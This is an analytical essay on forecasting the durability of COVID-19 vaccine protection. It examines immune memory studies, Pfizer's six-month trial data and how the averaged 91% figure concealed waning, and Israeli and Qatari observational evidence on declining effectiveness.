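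Part of this explanation was already available in 2021, when Martin Bachmann, an immunologist at the University of Bern, argued for vaccines that present the spikes much closer together. A forecaster who took the spacing argument seriously would have had reason to doubt that long germinal centre reactions would lead to long-lived plasma cells.

### The memory cells did persist

The forecast looks better when judged on memory cells. *The germinal centre B cell response to SARS-CoV-2* (2022) reports that germinal centres remained active for at least six months in some vaccinated people, confirming and strengthening the original observation. In *Evidence of SARS-CoV-2-Specific Memory B Cells Six Months After Vaccination*, Ciabattini, Pastore and colleagues (2021) followed 145 people given the Pfizer vaccine and still found spike-specific memory B cells after six months, although antibody had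 declined. *Trajectory of Spike-Specific B Cells Elicited by Two Doses of BNT162b2* reports that these cells were still present at nine months and shows that they could turn into antibody-secreting cells when restimulated in the laboratory.

Blood tests may underestimate immune memory from vaccination. Columbia University's *Immune Memory to COVID-19 Vaccination Is Stored Throughout the Body* (2024) reports vaccine-induced memory B cells and T cells in the lungs, spleen and bone marrow, including in people who seemed to have little immune memory in their blood.

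Memory cells mostly limit infections and rarely prevent them, so their survival fits with protection against severe disease outlasting protection against infection. It doesn't show that memory B cells were the cause, since T cells and the remaining antibody may also have contributed. Still, Ellebedy's prediction was broadly sound if read as one about immune memory and severe illness. The claim that antibody would settle at a protective level and make boosters unnecessary was wrong.

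### Signs in the blood a week after vaccination

Sampling lymph nodes or bone marrow is too invasive to use widely, so researchers have looked for early signs of a durable immune response in ordinary blood samples. In *System vaccinology analysis of predictors and mechanisms of antibody response durability* (2025), Mario Cortese, Thomas Hagan and colleagues first studied an experimental H5N1 bird flu vaccine, given with or without an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. They took blood from 50 volunteers about a dozen times over 100 days and used machine learning to search for early patterns that predicted later antibody levels.

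The most informative pattern appeared on day 7, in the activity of genes linked to platelets, the small cell fragments that help blood clot. Platelets break off from large bone marrow cells called megakaryocytes and carry some of their RNA into the blood, so they indirectly reflect activity in the marrow. The researchers also found a plausible mechanism. Megakaryocytes helped human plasma cells survive in the laboratory, and mice given the vaccine together with a drug that activates megakaryocytes had about six times as much antibody two months later.

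The team then tested the pattern on existing data from other trials. Stanford University's *Blood test can predict how long vaccine immunity will last* (2025) reports that the data covered 244 people and seven vaccines, including ones against COVID-19, malaria and yellow fever, but the paper's abstract gives six vaccines from seven trials. According to the university, the pattern predicted both which vaccines produced longer-lasting antibodies and which recipients kept their antibodies longer.

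Testing a pattern on several independent trials is a much stronger check than fitting it to one. But the trials were already complete, and the outcome measured was antibodies, not illness. The bird flu data covered only months, so predicting those results accurately would not show whether a vaccine lasts two years or twenty. The headline was also overstated, because the test does not yet exist. Bali Pulendran, who led the study, said the team "could develop" one, and he suspects that megakaryocytes are only part of the explanation.

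Follow-up work has not yet filled these gaps. Ji, Bekkari and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Adjuvants on Vaccine Immunity Through Hematopoietic Cells*, gave macaques a human papillomavirus vaccine with various adjuvants. After 54 weeks, animals given the best combination had about 14 times as much antibody as those given the standard adjuvant. Platelet-related genes responded differently to different adjuvants, but each group contained only four animals, and Ji and colleagues describe the work as a source of hypotheses. Sun and colleagues also point out that a high antibody level months later can come from a higher peak, a slower decline or both. Only a slower decline would mean that the antibody was more durable.

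For COVID-19 vaccines, the candidates are even less developed. Sun and colleagues describe a Korean study in which a common gut bacterium was associated with slower antibody decline after the Pfizer vaccine, but only 23 people had received that vaccine. *Mass cytometry of early immune remodeling after mRNA booster vaccination*, from October 2026, compared blood taken just before and 24 hours after a booster in 62 people who later had a documented breakthrough infection and 62 who did not. The researchers found some associations between infection and T cells that had not yet met their target, but they regard these as exploratory.

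Deichmann, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting antibody kinetics and duration of protection against SARS-CoV-2 following vaccination*, predicted each person's antibody curve and length of protection more directly, by applying a mathematical model to a few antibody tests. The model accounts for the large differences between individuals, but it needs data on how antibody levels usually decline after the same kind of vaccine, and in December 2020 nobody had collected such data for long enough.

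## The Pfizer trial's six-month results

While immunologists looked for signs of lasting immunity in lymph nodes and bone marrow, Pfizer's investigators kept counting COVID-19 cases in their large trial. Because the trial had a placebo group, these counts were the most direct evidence of how long protection lasted. Pfizer and BioNTech published results from the same cases twice in 2021, and the first report gave forecasters much more reason to expect lasting protection than the second did.

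### One set of cases, reported twice

On 1 April 2021, Pfizer and BioNTech (2021) announced an efficacy of 91.3% (interval 89.0 to 93.2), "measured seven days through up to six months after the second dose". The vaccine group had 77 cases and the placebo group 850.

On 28 July, Thomas, Moreira and colleagues (2021) posted *Six Month Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine* as a preprint, before peer review. They reported the same totals and 91.3% figure, and also split the time since the second dose into three periods.

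| Time since second dose | Cases, vaccine v placebo | Efficacy (95% interval) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days to under 2 months | 12 v 312 | 96.2% (93.3 to 98.1) | 3.8% |
| 2 to under 4 months | 46 v 449 | 90.1% (86.6 to 92.9) | 9.9% |
| 4 months or more | 24 v 128 | 83.7% (74.7 to 89.9) | 16.3% |
| Whole period | 82 v 889 | 91.2% (88.9 to 93.0) | 8.8% |

Relative risk here is the vaccine group's rate of illness as a share of the placebo group's, which equals 100% minus efficacy. The totals are slightly higher than 77 and 850 because the breakdown includes people who had caught the virus before.

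Both reports counted cases up to 13 March 2021, so the July preprint contained no newer cases, and the whole decline had already taken place when the companies announced 91.3%. FDA statisticians used the same date in a review that the House Oversight Committee (2024) later published. Among participants aged 16 and over, they counted 77 cases in the vaccine group and 833 in the placebo group, so the other 17 placebo cases were in 12- to 15-year-olds.

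Pfizer also knew when each case had occurred. Its *Listing of Subjects With First COVID-19 Occurrence After Dose 1* (2022) was stamped final on 1 April 2021 and became public a year later. It gives the date of each participant's first symptom and the number of days since their last dose. A statistician needed only to sort the cases by those days and divide by the time that participants had spent under observation to get the three efficacies. By 30 April, Pfizer had finished its *Summary of Clinical Efficacy* (2021) for the FDA, which includes a table of efficacy after the first dose in the same population that the July breakdown used.

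Pfizer could therefore have seen the decline in April. The documents do not show that anyone had calculated it by the day of the announcement or chose to leave it out. The companies called the April figures "topline" results and said they would submit detailed data for peer review. But the public waited 118 days for a breakdown that needed no new data, while governments were deciding whether to buy boosters.

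### How the average hid the decline

The relative risk for the whole period is a weighted average of the three relative risks. Each weight is the share of illnesses that the vaccine group would have had in that period without the vaccine, which one can estimate from the placebo group:

0.34 × 3.8% + 0.50 × 9.9% + 0.16 × 16.3% ≈ 8.8%

The last period matters most to a forecaster, but it had the smallest weight in the overall figure, because many participants had not reached it and few had spent two full months in it. If efficacy had stayed at 91.2% throughout, there would have been roughly 28, 41 and 13 cases in the vaccine group in the three periods. The actual numbers were 12, 46 and 24. Both sets add up to 82 and give the same overall efficacy, so nobody could tell from the April figure whether protection was steady, falling or rising.

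The phrase "up to six months" also suggested more data on the sixth month than the trial had. Pfizer's *Response to FDA Information Request* (2023), written in August 2021, reports that among participants aged 16 and over, only 8.4% of the vaccine group and about 6% of the placebo group reached six months of blinded follow-up, the time before they learned which injection they had received. The April announcement mentioned more than 12,000 vaccinated people with at least six months of follow-up, but this was safety follow-up, which Thomas and colleagues make clear included time after unblinding.

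### What people predicted from 91.3%

Some news reports presented the average efficacy over the period as the efficacy at its end. Healio's *Pfizer and BioNTech say vaccine is 91% effective at 6 months* (2021) did so in its headline, although its text gave the period correctly. Medical Xpress' *Pfizer/BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine highly effective six months after second dose* (2021), which drew on a CBS News report, put efficacy at more than 91% "six months after people get their second dose". Both figures came from the companies' announcement, which did not present them as efficacy at six months. The best estimate of efficacy from month four onwards was 83.7%.

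*Ongoing trial show Pfizer COVID-19 vaccines remain highly effective after six months*, a news report reposted by the university site Western Today, said that protection "likely lasts even longer than that" and credited this forecast to "vaccine experts". The companies did not predict in their announcement how long protection would last. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said the results gave "further confidence in our vaccine's overall effectiveness", and Ugur Sahin, who ran BioNTech, welcomed the strong efficacy in longer follow-up.

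The experts' forecast was almost certain to come true in a weak sense, because protection that averages 91% over several months is unlikely to disappear in the next month. But the experts didn't say how much protection would remain or for how long, and a reader who had just seen the 91% figure could easily have assumed that protection would stay at that level.

Thomas and colleagues were cautious in July too. They described an average decline of about 6% every two months and said only further follow-up could show whether and when people would need a booster. Two days later, Mahase's BMJ news report, *Covid-19*, put the decline in its headline. The report gave 83.7% as the efficacy "at four months", but that figure covers the whole period from month four onwards.

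### From month five to month twelve

A fall from 96% to 84% sounds modest. Over the same time, though, vaccinated people's relative risk rose from 3.8% to 16.3%, more than a fourfold increase. The two descriptions suggest different ways to extend the trend. Taking months 1, 3 and 5 as the approximate middles of the three periods, one can draw each curve through the first and last points:

straight line: relative risk = 16.3% + 3.1% × (month − 5)

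constant growth: relative risk = 16.3% × 1.44^(month − 5)

If vaccinated people's relative risk rises linearly, it increases by about 3.1 percentage points a month. If it grows exponentially, it increases by 44% each month and doubles in a little under two months.

| Months since second dose | Observed efficacy | Straight line | Constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 92% |
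| 5 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 7 | – | 77% | 66% |
| 9 | – | 71% | 30% |
| 12 | – | 62% | below zero |

The curves stay within about two points of each other during the trial, but by month 12 most of the protection remains on one curve and none on the other. If the relative risk kept growing at a constant rate, it would pass 100% at about month 10 and reach 208% at month 12, meaning that vaccinated people would fall ill about twice as often as unvaccinated people. Waning alone cannot raise the relative risk above 100%, so the growth would have to slow at some point. It may already have been slowing, since the relative risk rose 2.6-fold between the first two periods and 1.6-fold between the last two. If the later rate had continued, efficacy at month 12 would have been about 7%.

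The straight line fits the middle period better, but constant growth gives 92% for month 3, which is still within that period's interval of 86.6% to 92.9%. The trial data therefore could not show which curve was right. The straight-line forecast for month 12 is also uncertain, ranging from 37% to 79% depending on where the true efficacy in the last period fell within its interval.

The curve that Khoury and colleagues had published in May gives a third forecast, based on antibody levels rather than the trend in cases. With the Pfizer vaccine's starting titre of 2.4 and the 108-day antibody half-life they used, it predicts 82% efficacy at month 5 and 53% at month 12. The first figure is close to what the trial found, though the curve starts too low, at 93%, and so predicts too small a fall. Neither simple extension of the trend should hold for long, because on this curve a vaccinated person's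 risk grows quickly in relative terms while nearly everyone is well protected, and more slowly as it approaches the risk of an unvaccinated person.

### Waning or something else?

Most of the decline probably came from waning. Delta cannot explain it, because 130 of the trial's 152 sites were in the United States, where Delta became dominant only months after the 13 March cut-off. Alpha was spreading there by early 2021, but vaccinated people's antibodies neutralised it nearly as well as the original virus. In late June, Deepta Bhattacharya predicted in the New York Times that any need for boosters would come from variants and not from waning. Pfizer's data already contained evidence against this forecast, but outsiders could not see it for another month.

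The trial provided little evidence on whether variants could escape the vaccine's protection. In South Africa, where Beta was dominant, all nine cases were in the placebo group. The companies reported this as 100% efficacy, and Sahin said it showed that a vaccine could protect against circulating variants. The confidence interval ran from 53.5% to 100%, so the result ruled out a complete loss of protection against Beta but not a large one.

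Measured efficacy can also fall when no one's protection has changed, through what epidemiologists call depletion of susceptibles. The people most likely to catch the virus, because of their work or their biology, tend to fall ill early. In the placebo group many of them soon drop out of the count, while in the vaccine group most are protected and stay in it. The remaining placebo recipients are then a lower-risk group than the remaining vaccine recipients, so the gap between the two groups' case rates narrows.

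Janvin and Stensrud (2024), in *Quantification of vaccine waning as a challenge effect*, worked out how much of the decline this could explain. They imagined a trial in which volunteers get the vaccine or a placebo, stay isolated until a chosen date and are then exposed to the virus. Nobody can fall ill before that date, so there is no depletion. Data from the real trial can set limits on the imagined trial's result but cannot determine it exactly.

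Efficacy was 95% in the trial's first period, which ran from 11 days after the first dose to two months after the second. In the next two months, 2.9% of the placebo group and 0.3% of the vaccine group fell ill, an efficacy of 90%. If the 2.0% of placebo recipients who fell ill in the first period had instead been isolated until the second, and all had fallen ill then, the placebo group's risk would have been 4.9% and efficacy 94%. In this extreme case, the depletion of susceptible placebo recipients accounts for nearly all of the fall from 95% to 90%.

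When Janvin and Stensrud extended the second period to day 190, they estimated an efficacy of only 91% even under the most favourable assumptions, and could rule out constant protection. Depletion of susceptible participants was unlikely to have a large effect, because only about one in twenty placebo recipients fell ill during the whole trial.

Perényi, Janvin and Stensrud (2025), in *A simple and powerful test of vaccine waning*, developed a more sensitive test. They divided the cases in each period by the number of people originally assigned to the group, whereas the usual efficacy estimate for a later period excludes anyone who has already been ill. If each person's susceptibility is constant, and certain other assumptions hold, the ratio of this proportion in the vaccine group to that in the placebo group should not change over time. In the Pfizer trial, the early ratio was 0.48 times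 the later one (interval 0.279 to 0.825), which is hard to reconcile with no waning even over the first four months. The test does not measure how fast protection waned, and it can wrongly indicate waning if the circulating strains change between the two periods.

Janvin and Stensrud also suggest that the data published in December 2020 could have given earlier evidence of waning. That seems optimistic, because only eight vaccinated people had fallen ill with COVID-19 by then, and the pair's own main analysis, with four months of follow-up, could not rule out constant protection.

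All of this concerns symptomatic disease. The trial had not yet reported on infection without symptoms, and the vaccine group had too few severe cases to show whether protection against severe disease was falling. By the FDA's definition, there was one severe case in the vaccine group and 21 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 95.3% (confidence interval 71.0 to 99.9). By the definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, there were none and 32. The journal version, *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months*, appeared on 15 September and gave an efficacy against severe disease of 96.7% (80.3 to 99.9).

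### Moderna's flatter line

By contrast, efficacy in the longer follow-up of Moderna's trial was 93.2% against COVID-19 and 98.2% against severe disease, with no change noted after four months, according to Hatzakis and colleagues. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of about 93% at month 12, compared with 62% from a straight-line extension of the Pfizer results.

Although efficacy was stable, neutralising antibody fell about fivefold over roughly the same length of time in the small group of Moderna volunteers that Doria-Rose and colleagues followed. Khoury and colleagues' curve can reconcile the two findings. Moderna's vaccine produced a higher starting titre than Pfizer's, so its recipients could lose more antibody before many of them became vulnerable. By the same calculation as before, Moderna's efficacy would fall from 96% to 89% by month 5, a change that a trial could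 easily miss, and then to 66% by month 12.

On that reading, Moderna's recipients would lose protection as Pfizer's did, but some months later. The evidence is indirect, because nobody had randomly assigned people to one vaccine or the other, and the two trials differed in their participants, sites and timing. But a forecaster with both the efficacy and the antibody results had good reason not to assume that Moderna's efficacy would stay flat.

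### Losing the placebo group

More time would have separated the curves, but by spring 2021 most of the placebo group had received the vaccine. According to the FDA, from 14 December 2020 the investigators told participants aged 16 and over whether they had received vaccine or placebo once they became eligible for vaccination under local recommendations, and offered the vaccine to placebo recipients.

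The ethical case for vaccinating the placebo group was strong. At the rates Janvin and Stensrud estimated for months two to four, keeping 20,000 people on placebo for two more months would have led to about 520 illnesses that the vaccine could have prevented. About 20 of those would have been severe by the CDC's definition, based on the ratio of severe cases to all cases in the April announcement. The investigators would have been withholding a vaccine that they knew to be highly effective and that health authorities were recommending to the same people. Thomas and colleagues called the need to vaccinate placebo recipients both ethical and practical. Participants could leave the trial and get the vaccine elsewhere, so refusing it to them might not have preserved the comparison between the vaccine and placebo groups.

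On the other hand, better knowledge of when protection fades could have helped many millions of people, and the investigators could have vaccinated the placebo group and still studied waning. The blinded crossover that some FDA advisers favoured in December would have given everyone the vaccine without revealing who had received it first, which would have kept a fair comparison between early and late recipients. Telling participants what they had received was therefore harder to justify than vaccinating the placebo group.

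Investigators could still compare people vaccinated in 2020 with those vaccinated months later, since random assignment had determined who was in each group, and they planned to follow the original vaccine recipients for two years. But participants now knew whether they had first received the vaccine or a placebo, which could affect how careful they were and how readily they sought a test. Investigators could also no longer measure protection by comparing vaccinated people's risk with that of unvaccinated people.

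A later trial illustrates the second loss. In October 2021, Pfizer and BioNTech (2021) reported that a booster had a relative efficacy of 95.6% while Delta was dominant, so boosted people fell ill at 4.4% of the rate of people with only two doses. Two doses were still about 77% effective if boosted people had 1% of an unvaccinated person's risk, but only about 9% effective if they had 4%. The trial gave good evidence that a booster helped, but it had no unvaccinated group, so it could not show how much protection people had lost.

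Comparisons without randomisation can also mislead because people who choose a booster may differ from those who don't. *Debiasing hazard-based, time-varying vaccine effects using vaccine-irrelevant infections* (Ashby, Follmann and colleagues, 2025) checked for this in Moderna's trial using illnesses caused by 20 other pathogens. A COVID-19 booster should not prevent those illnesses, so a difference in their frequency between boosted and unboosted people points to a difference in exposure or behaviour. After this correction, the booster appeared more effective and longer-lasting against Omicron than the standard analysis had suggested.

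## Israel's infection data in the summer of 2021

While Pfizer's trial was losing its placebo group, Israel's health ministry was recording infections across a country that had used Pfizer's vaccine. In July 2021 its estimate of effectiveness against infection fell from 94% to 64%, and then to 39%. The ministry could not tell how much of this fall was due to waning, the new Delta variant or flaws in the comparison. By the end of August, researchers had found strong evidence of waning by comparing vaccinated people with one another.

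### Why Israel saw the problem first

Israel began vaccinating health workers and people aged 60 or over on 20 December 2020. Everyone aged 16 or over became eligible on 4 February 2021. The country relied on the Pfizer vaccine, and nearly everyone had the second dose three weeks after the first. By April, 88% of people over 50 had received both doses, according to *Effectiveness of mRNA BNT162b2 Vaccine 6 Months after Vaccination* (2022). Residents could take free PCR tests, which detect the virus's genetic material. The health ministry kept vaccination dates, test results and hospital records in one national database.

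*Waning immunity of the BNT162b2 vaccine* (Goldberg, Mandel and colleagues, 2021) reports that infections had fallen more than a hundredfold by May, to a few dozen a week. In June they began doubling about every ten days, and Delta caused more than 98% of them. By then most vaccinated Israelis were about five months past their second dose. Delta had reached Britain earlier, in the spring, when vaccinations there were more recent. Britain had also usually left a longer gap between doses.

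Low infection rates in the spring also made any earlier decline in protection hard to see. Even a person whose protection had halved by May was very unlikely to catch the virus, because so little of it was circulating. Any protection Israelis had lost since the winter therefore became visible within a few weeks, just as Delta arrived.

### From 94% to 39%

On 5 July, Israel's health ministry put vaccine effectiveness against infection at 64% for the four weeks from 6 June. Cyprus Mail (2021) reported 94.3% for the previous five weeks. Protection against hospitalisation had fallen much less, from 98% to 93%. On 23 July, *Israeli health ministry says Pfizer vaccine prevents severe sickness—but not infection* (Benmeleh, 2021) reported a new estimate of 39% against infection, with protection against severe disease still strong.

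Waning alone could hardly have reduced measured effectiveness so fast. In the first drop, vaccinated people's relative risk rose from 5.7% to 36%, a sixfold increase in about a month. In Pfizer's trial, it took about four months to rise fourfold. The 94.3% estimate was also unreliable, because it came from weeks with very few infections.

Many people doubted the figures at the time. Inquirer's *Israel sees drop in Pfizer vaccine protection vs infections*, a Reuters report, noted that the ministry had given no further details with its 64% estimate, so outsiders could not check it. CBN's *Israel's Health Ministry* cited a report in the newspaper Haaretz that even members of the ministry's epidemiology team questioned the analysis, and quoted a warning of "enormous methodological challenges". Ran Balicer, an epidemiologist who advised the government, said it was too early to estimate protection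 against Delta precisely, according to Middle East Eye.

Other estimates were higher. The news report *Double dose of Pfizer vaccine is 64% effective against Delta variant* cites a Hebrew University estimate of 70% protection against infection with Delta. A British study had found 88%, but *Modelling COVID-19 vaccine breakthrough infections in highly vaccinated Israel* points out that most of its participants were within four months of vaccination, so the British and Israeli figures could both be right.

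### Why the estimates were hard to interpret

*Israel data reportedly shows drop in efficacy of Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine* (Odenheimer, 2021) cited an Israeli news site that attributed the drop to Delta and the end of restrictions. Waning protection was an equally plausible explanation, and it could have contributed alongside them. The estimates also depended on comparing vaccinated people with the unvaccinated, who by July were a small and unusual minority.

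Some unvaccinated people had already had COVID-19 without testing positive. Suppose the vaccine cuts the risk of infection by 80%, but a third of unvaccinated people have had an unrecorded infection that cuts their risk by 90%. The unvaccinated group has only 70% of the infections it would otherwise have, so the vaccine appears to be 71% effective (1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.70). As more unvaccinated people catch the virus unnoticed, measured effectiveness falls even if vaccinated people lose no protection.

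Differences in testing between vaccinated and unvaccinated people could bias the estimate in either direction. If infected vaccinated people are 1.5 times as likely to get tested as infected unvaccinated people, a true effectiveness of 80% appears as 70%. If they are less likely to get tested, the estimate is too high. Hospitals tested everyone with severe respiratory disease, so this bias hardly affects the figures for severe COVID-19.

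Recorded infection rates also differed widely between communities. Goldberg and colleagues estimated that, among vaccinated people in July, the rate for ultra-Orthodox Jews was about half that of the general Jewish population, and the rate for Arab citizens was about a quarter. Both communities had been slower to get vaccinated. Unvaccinated people were therefore more likely to live in communities with lower recorded infection rates, which made the vaccine look less effective in national figures.

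### How pooling age groups makes a vaccine look weak

In mid-August, many people were alarmed that nearly 60% of Israelis in hospital with severe COVID-19 were fully vaccinated. The health ministry's figures for 15 August show why this statistic was misleading.

| Age | Unvaccinated people | Severely ill | Per 100,000 | Vaccinated people | Severely ill | Per 100,000 | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
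| 12–49 | 1.12 million | 43 | 3.9 | 3.50 million | 11 | 0.3 | 92% |
| 50 and over | 0.19 million | 171 | 91.9 | 2.13 million | 290 | 13.6 | 85% |
| All | 1.30 million | 214 | 16.4 | 5.63 million | 301 | 5.3 | 67% |

The vaccine is 92% effective in the younger group and 85% effective in the older one, but only 67% effective when the two are combined. The combined figure is lower because the vaccinated group was older, and older people were at greater risk of severe illness. Of the vaccinated, 62% were under 50, compared with 86% of the unvaccinated. Among unvaccinated people, those over 50 were about 24 times as likely to be severely ill as those under 50.

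Giving the vaccinated the same age mix as the unvaccinated corrects for this. The rate among the vaccinated would then be 0.86 × 0.3 + 0.14 × 13.6, or about 2.2 per 100,000, and effectiveness would be 87%.

Jeffrey Morris, a biostatistician at the University of Pennsylvania, drew wide attention to the problem. In *What do new Israeli data say about effect of vaccines & boosters* (2021), he warned that the pooled data could make the vaccine appear useless even against death. He added that children also had to be excluded from the younger group.

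Even when split by age, the ministry's figures have limits, because they count patients who were severely ill on one day and include people with earlier infections in the unvaccinated group. Americans for BGU's *COVID Vaccines Are Working* (2021) reports that, a week earlier, the rates among people over 60 were 85.6 per 100,000 for the unvaccinated and 16.3 for the vaccinated, an effectiveness of 81%. The vaccine was still preventing most severe disease, but these figures could not show whether protection had fallen from 95% or had been lower in older people all along.

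### Comparing January with March

Goldberg and colleagues avoided most of these problems by leaving unvaccinated people out of their main analysis. They compared people who had become fully vaccinated at different times, defined as seven days after the second dose, and recorded who tested positive between 11 and 31 July. Because everyone faced the same variant during the same three weeks, Delta's ability to evade the vaccine would raise infection rates both in people vaccinated in January and in those vaccinated in March, but it would not by itself make the rate higher in the January group.

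The team excluded people with a recorded earlier infection and those who had been abroad in July. Johns Hopkins' *Waning Immunity after the BNT162b2 Vaccine in Israel*, a review of the final version, gives totals of 4,791,398 people, 13,426 infections and 403 severe cases. Severe disease meant COVID-19 pneumonia with more than 30 breaths a minute, blood oxygen saturation below 94% without extra oxygen, or poor transfer of oxygen from the lungs to the blood.

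In the preprint, 3.2 of every 1,000 people aged 60 or over who were fully vaccinated in late January tested positive, compared with 1.7 of those vaccinated in March. To allow for other differences, the team fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts:

expected infections = number of people × e^(baseline + vaccination period + age + sex + week + past tests + community)

Each term in the brackets is estimated from the data, and the effect of the vaccination period could differ by age. For people aged 60 or over, the term for early March is 0.49 lower than the term for late January, so the January group's infection rate was e^0.49, or about 1.6, times that of otherwise similar people vaccinated in early March. The unadjusted ratio was 1.9, so measured differences between the groups explained roughly a third of the January group's excess infection rate.

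*Waning immunity after the BNT162B2 vaccine in Israel*, by Goldberg, Mandel and colleagues, gives the final results. For each age group, the comparison starts with the month when everyone of that age became eligible, because younger people vaccinated before then were mostly health workers or patients at high risk.

| Age | Infection: groups compared | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Severe disease: groups compared | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
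|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and over | January v March | 1.6 (1.3 to 2.0) | January v March | 1.8 (1.1 to 2.9) |
| 40–59 | February v April | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.1) | February v March | 2.2 (0.6 to 7.7) |
| 16–39 | March v May | 1.6 (1.3 to 2.0) | – | too few cases |

In each age group, people vaccinated two months earlier had a 60% to 70% higher infection rate, although the months compared differed between groups. People vaccinated in March had the lower rate among those over 60 but the higher rate among those under 40. That would be unexpected if early vaccinees had simply been unusual people.

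The evidence on severe disease is more limited, because the preprint recorded only 18 severe cases in the whole March group aged 60 or over. The ratios for severe disease (1.8) and infection (1.6) in this age group are similar, which suggests that people vaccinated in January had more severe disease mainly because more of them became infected. Once infected, they were about 1.1 times as likely as the March group to become severely ill, a difference far too small for these data to establish.

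A supplementary analysis for the preprint included unvaccinated people. Among people aged 60 or over, effectiveness against infection was 57% for those vaccinated in late January and 73% for those vaccinated in early March. Effectiveness against severe disease was 86% for the January group and 91% for the March group. These figures are open to the same objections as the ministry's estimates, so the ratios between vaccinated groups are more trustworthy.

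### What else could have separated the groups

People who got the vaccine in January may have differed from those who waited until March. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins noted that Goldberg and colleagues had no data on chronic illness or on behaviour such as mask-wearing. Sicker people might have sought the vaccine early and also responded to it less well.

Arab citizens made up 5% of those vaccinated in late January but 32% of those vaccinated in April. Their recorded infection rate was so low that the later groups would have looked better protected even without waning. This could have seriously biased the comparison, so the team adjusted for community. They got similar results when they restricted the analysis to the general Jewish population.

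The researchers tried to adjust for testing habits by counting how many PCR tests each person had taken before the vaccination campaign. Among people with the same level of past testing, most vaccination groups took similar numbers of tests in July, but the January group did not. That matters because the comparison among people over 60 starts from January. If it starts from early February instead, the preprint's figures give a ratio of 1.4 relative to early March, which is smaller but still clear.

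Unrecorded infections could also look like waning. People vaccinated in March had gone through the winter wave unvaccinated, so more of them may have been infected without noticing and gained extra immunity. But if such an infection cut later risk by 90%, about 42% of the March group and nobody in the January group would need to have had one to produce a ratio of 1.6. That is very unlikely in a country where testing was free.

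### Two health funds

Israelis belong to one of several health funds, which provide their care and keep their records. Researchers at two of these funds made similar comparisons using data up to late July.

*Correlation of SARS-CoV-2-breakthrough infections to time-from-vaccine* (Mizrahi, Lotan and colleagues, 2021) used data from Maccabi, which covers about a quarter of the population. It paired 329,177 people vaccinated in January or February with the same number vaccinated in March or April, matching them on age group, sex, city and socioeconomic status. Between 1 June and 27 July, the early group had 1,151 infections and the late group 760. After further adjustment, the early group's risk was 1.51 times the late group's (1.38 to 1.66). People vaccinated in January had 2.26 times the risk of those vaccinated in April (1.80 to 3.01). The early group had 15 hospitalisations and the late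 group 4, too few to establish a difference.

Mizrahi and colleagues had records of chronic illnesses, which Goldberg and colleagues lacked, and adjusting for these illnesses barely changed the result. They also matched people by city, which accounted for much of the local variation in exposure. A second Maccabi analysis, *Effectiveness of mRNA BNT162b2 Vaccine 6 Months after Vaccination*, found a ratio of 1.6. It also showed that average spike-binding antibody levels fell tenfold between the first and sixth months after vaccination, though different people were tested each month.

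Researchers at Leumit, a smaller fund with around 700,000 members, studied 33,993 vaccinated adults who took a PCR test between 15 May and 26 July, of whom 608 tested positive. They split the tests at the median time since the second dose, 146 days. The odds of a positive result were 3.00 times as high after the longer interval in people aged 60 or over, 2.29 times in those aged 40 to 59 and 1.74 times in those aged 18 to 39.

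These larger ratios are less reliable because people tested in late July were both further from their second dose and exposed to far more virus than people tested in May. Suppose protection does not wane at all, and 0.5% of tests are positive early in the period and 3% late in it. If 70% of the tests in the long-interval group are late, compared with 30% in the short-interval group, the groups' positive rates will be 2.25% and 1.25%, a ratio of 1.8. The Leumit researchers adjusted for illness, community and socioeconomic status but not for the date of the test, and most of their infections came in the final two weeks.

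The Maccabi and Leumit studies are also not independent of Goldberg and colleagues' work. The national database included members of both funds, so many of the same infections probably appear in more than one study. The two studies show that the finding held under different methods, but independent confirmation had to come from another country.

### Month by month in Qatar

Qatar had also used the Pfizer vaccine with a three-week gap, and tested about 5% of its population every week. Chemaitelly, Tang and colleagues, in *Waning of BNT162b2 vaccine protection against SARS-CoV-2 infection in Qatar*, posted their first results on 27 August 2021. They used a test-negative design, which compares people who tested positive with people who took a test and were negative:

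effectiveness = 1 − (vaccinated ÷ unvaccinated among positives) ÷ (vaccinated ÷ unvaccinated among negatives)

Everyone in the comparison had taken a test, which reduces bias from testing habits. The team also matched each person who tested positive with someone of the same sex, age group and nationality who tested negative in the same week and had taken the test for the same reason.

The journal version, *Waning of BNT162b2 Vaccine Protection against SARS-CoV-2 Infection in Qatar* (Chemaitelly, Tang and colleagues, 2021), extended the data to 5 September. Its monthly estimates of effectiveness against infection were as follows.

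| Month after second dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 77.5% | 73.2% | 69.6% | 51.7% | 22.5% | 17.3% | 22.3% |

Effectiveness against severe, critical or fatal disease was about 96% in the first two months and between 84% and 100% in the next four. It was 56% from month seven, but few people had been followed that long and severe cases were rare. CIDRAP's *Protection, immune response fall after Pfizer COVID vaccine, data show* reports that by 30 August only 106 people had been hospitalised after two doses.

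The Qatari preprint's estimate of protection against infection after six months, about 17%, is far below the 50% to 58% that Goldberg and colleagues estimated for the different age groups vaccinated in January. Part of the difference may come from what each country counted. Only about a quarter of the infections in the Qatari preprint were detected because of symptoms, and the vaccine protected less well against infections without symptoms. As in Israel, unrecorded infections could also have given unvaccinated people immunity, which would make the vaccine look less protective. But to explain the whole fall in protection between months one and five, about four in five unvaccinated people would have had to gain strong immunity this way.

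The mix of variants changes from month to month in the Qatari table, unlike in Goldberg and colleagues' comparison. The early months mostly reflect Beta, which dominated in the spring, and the later ones increasingly reflect Delta. Chemaitelly and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each variant and saw the same pattern, though with far fewer infections. Laboratory screening had classed only 3,223 of the preprint's 209,875 infections as Delta.

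Qatar's data on severe disease were least informative about older people, who were most at risk. The median age of participants was 31, and Mahase noted that only 9% of the population was over 50. Qatar also defined severe disease more strictly, using an oxygen saturation threshold of 90% instead of Israel's 94%. Stable protection in Qatar is therefore compatible with a modest decline among older Israelis.

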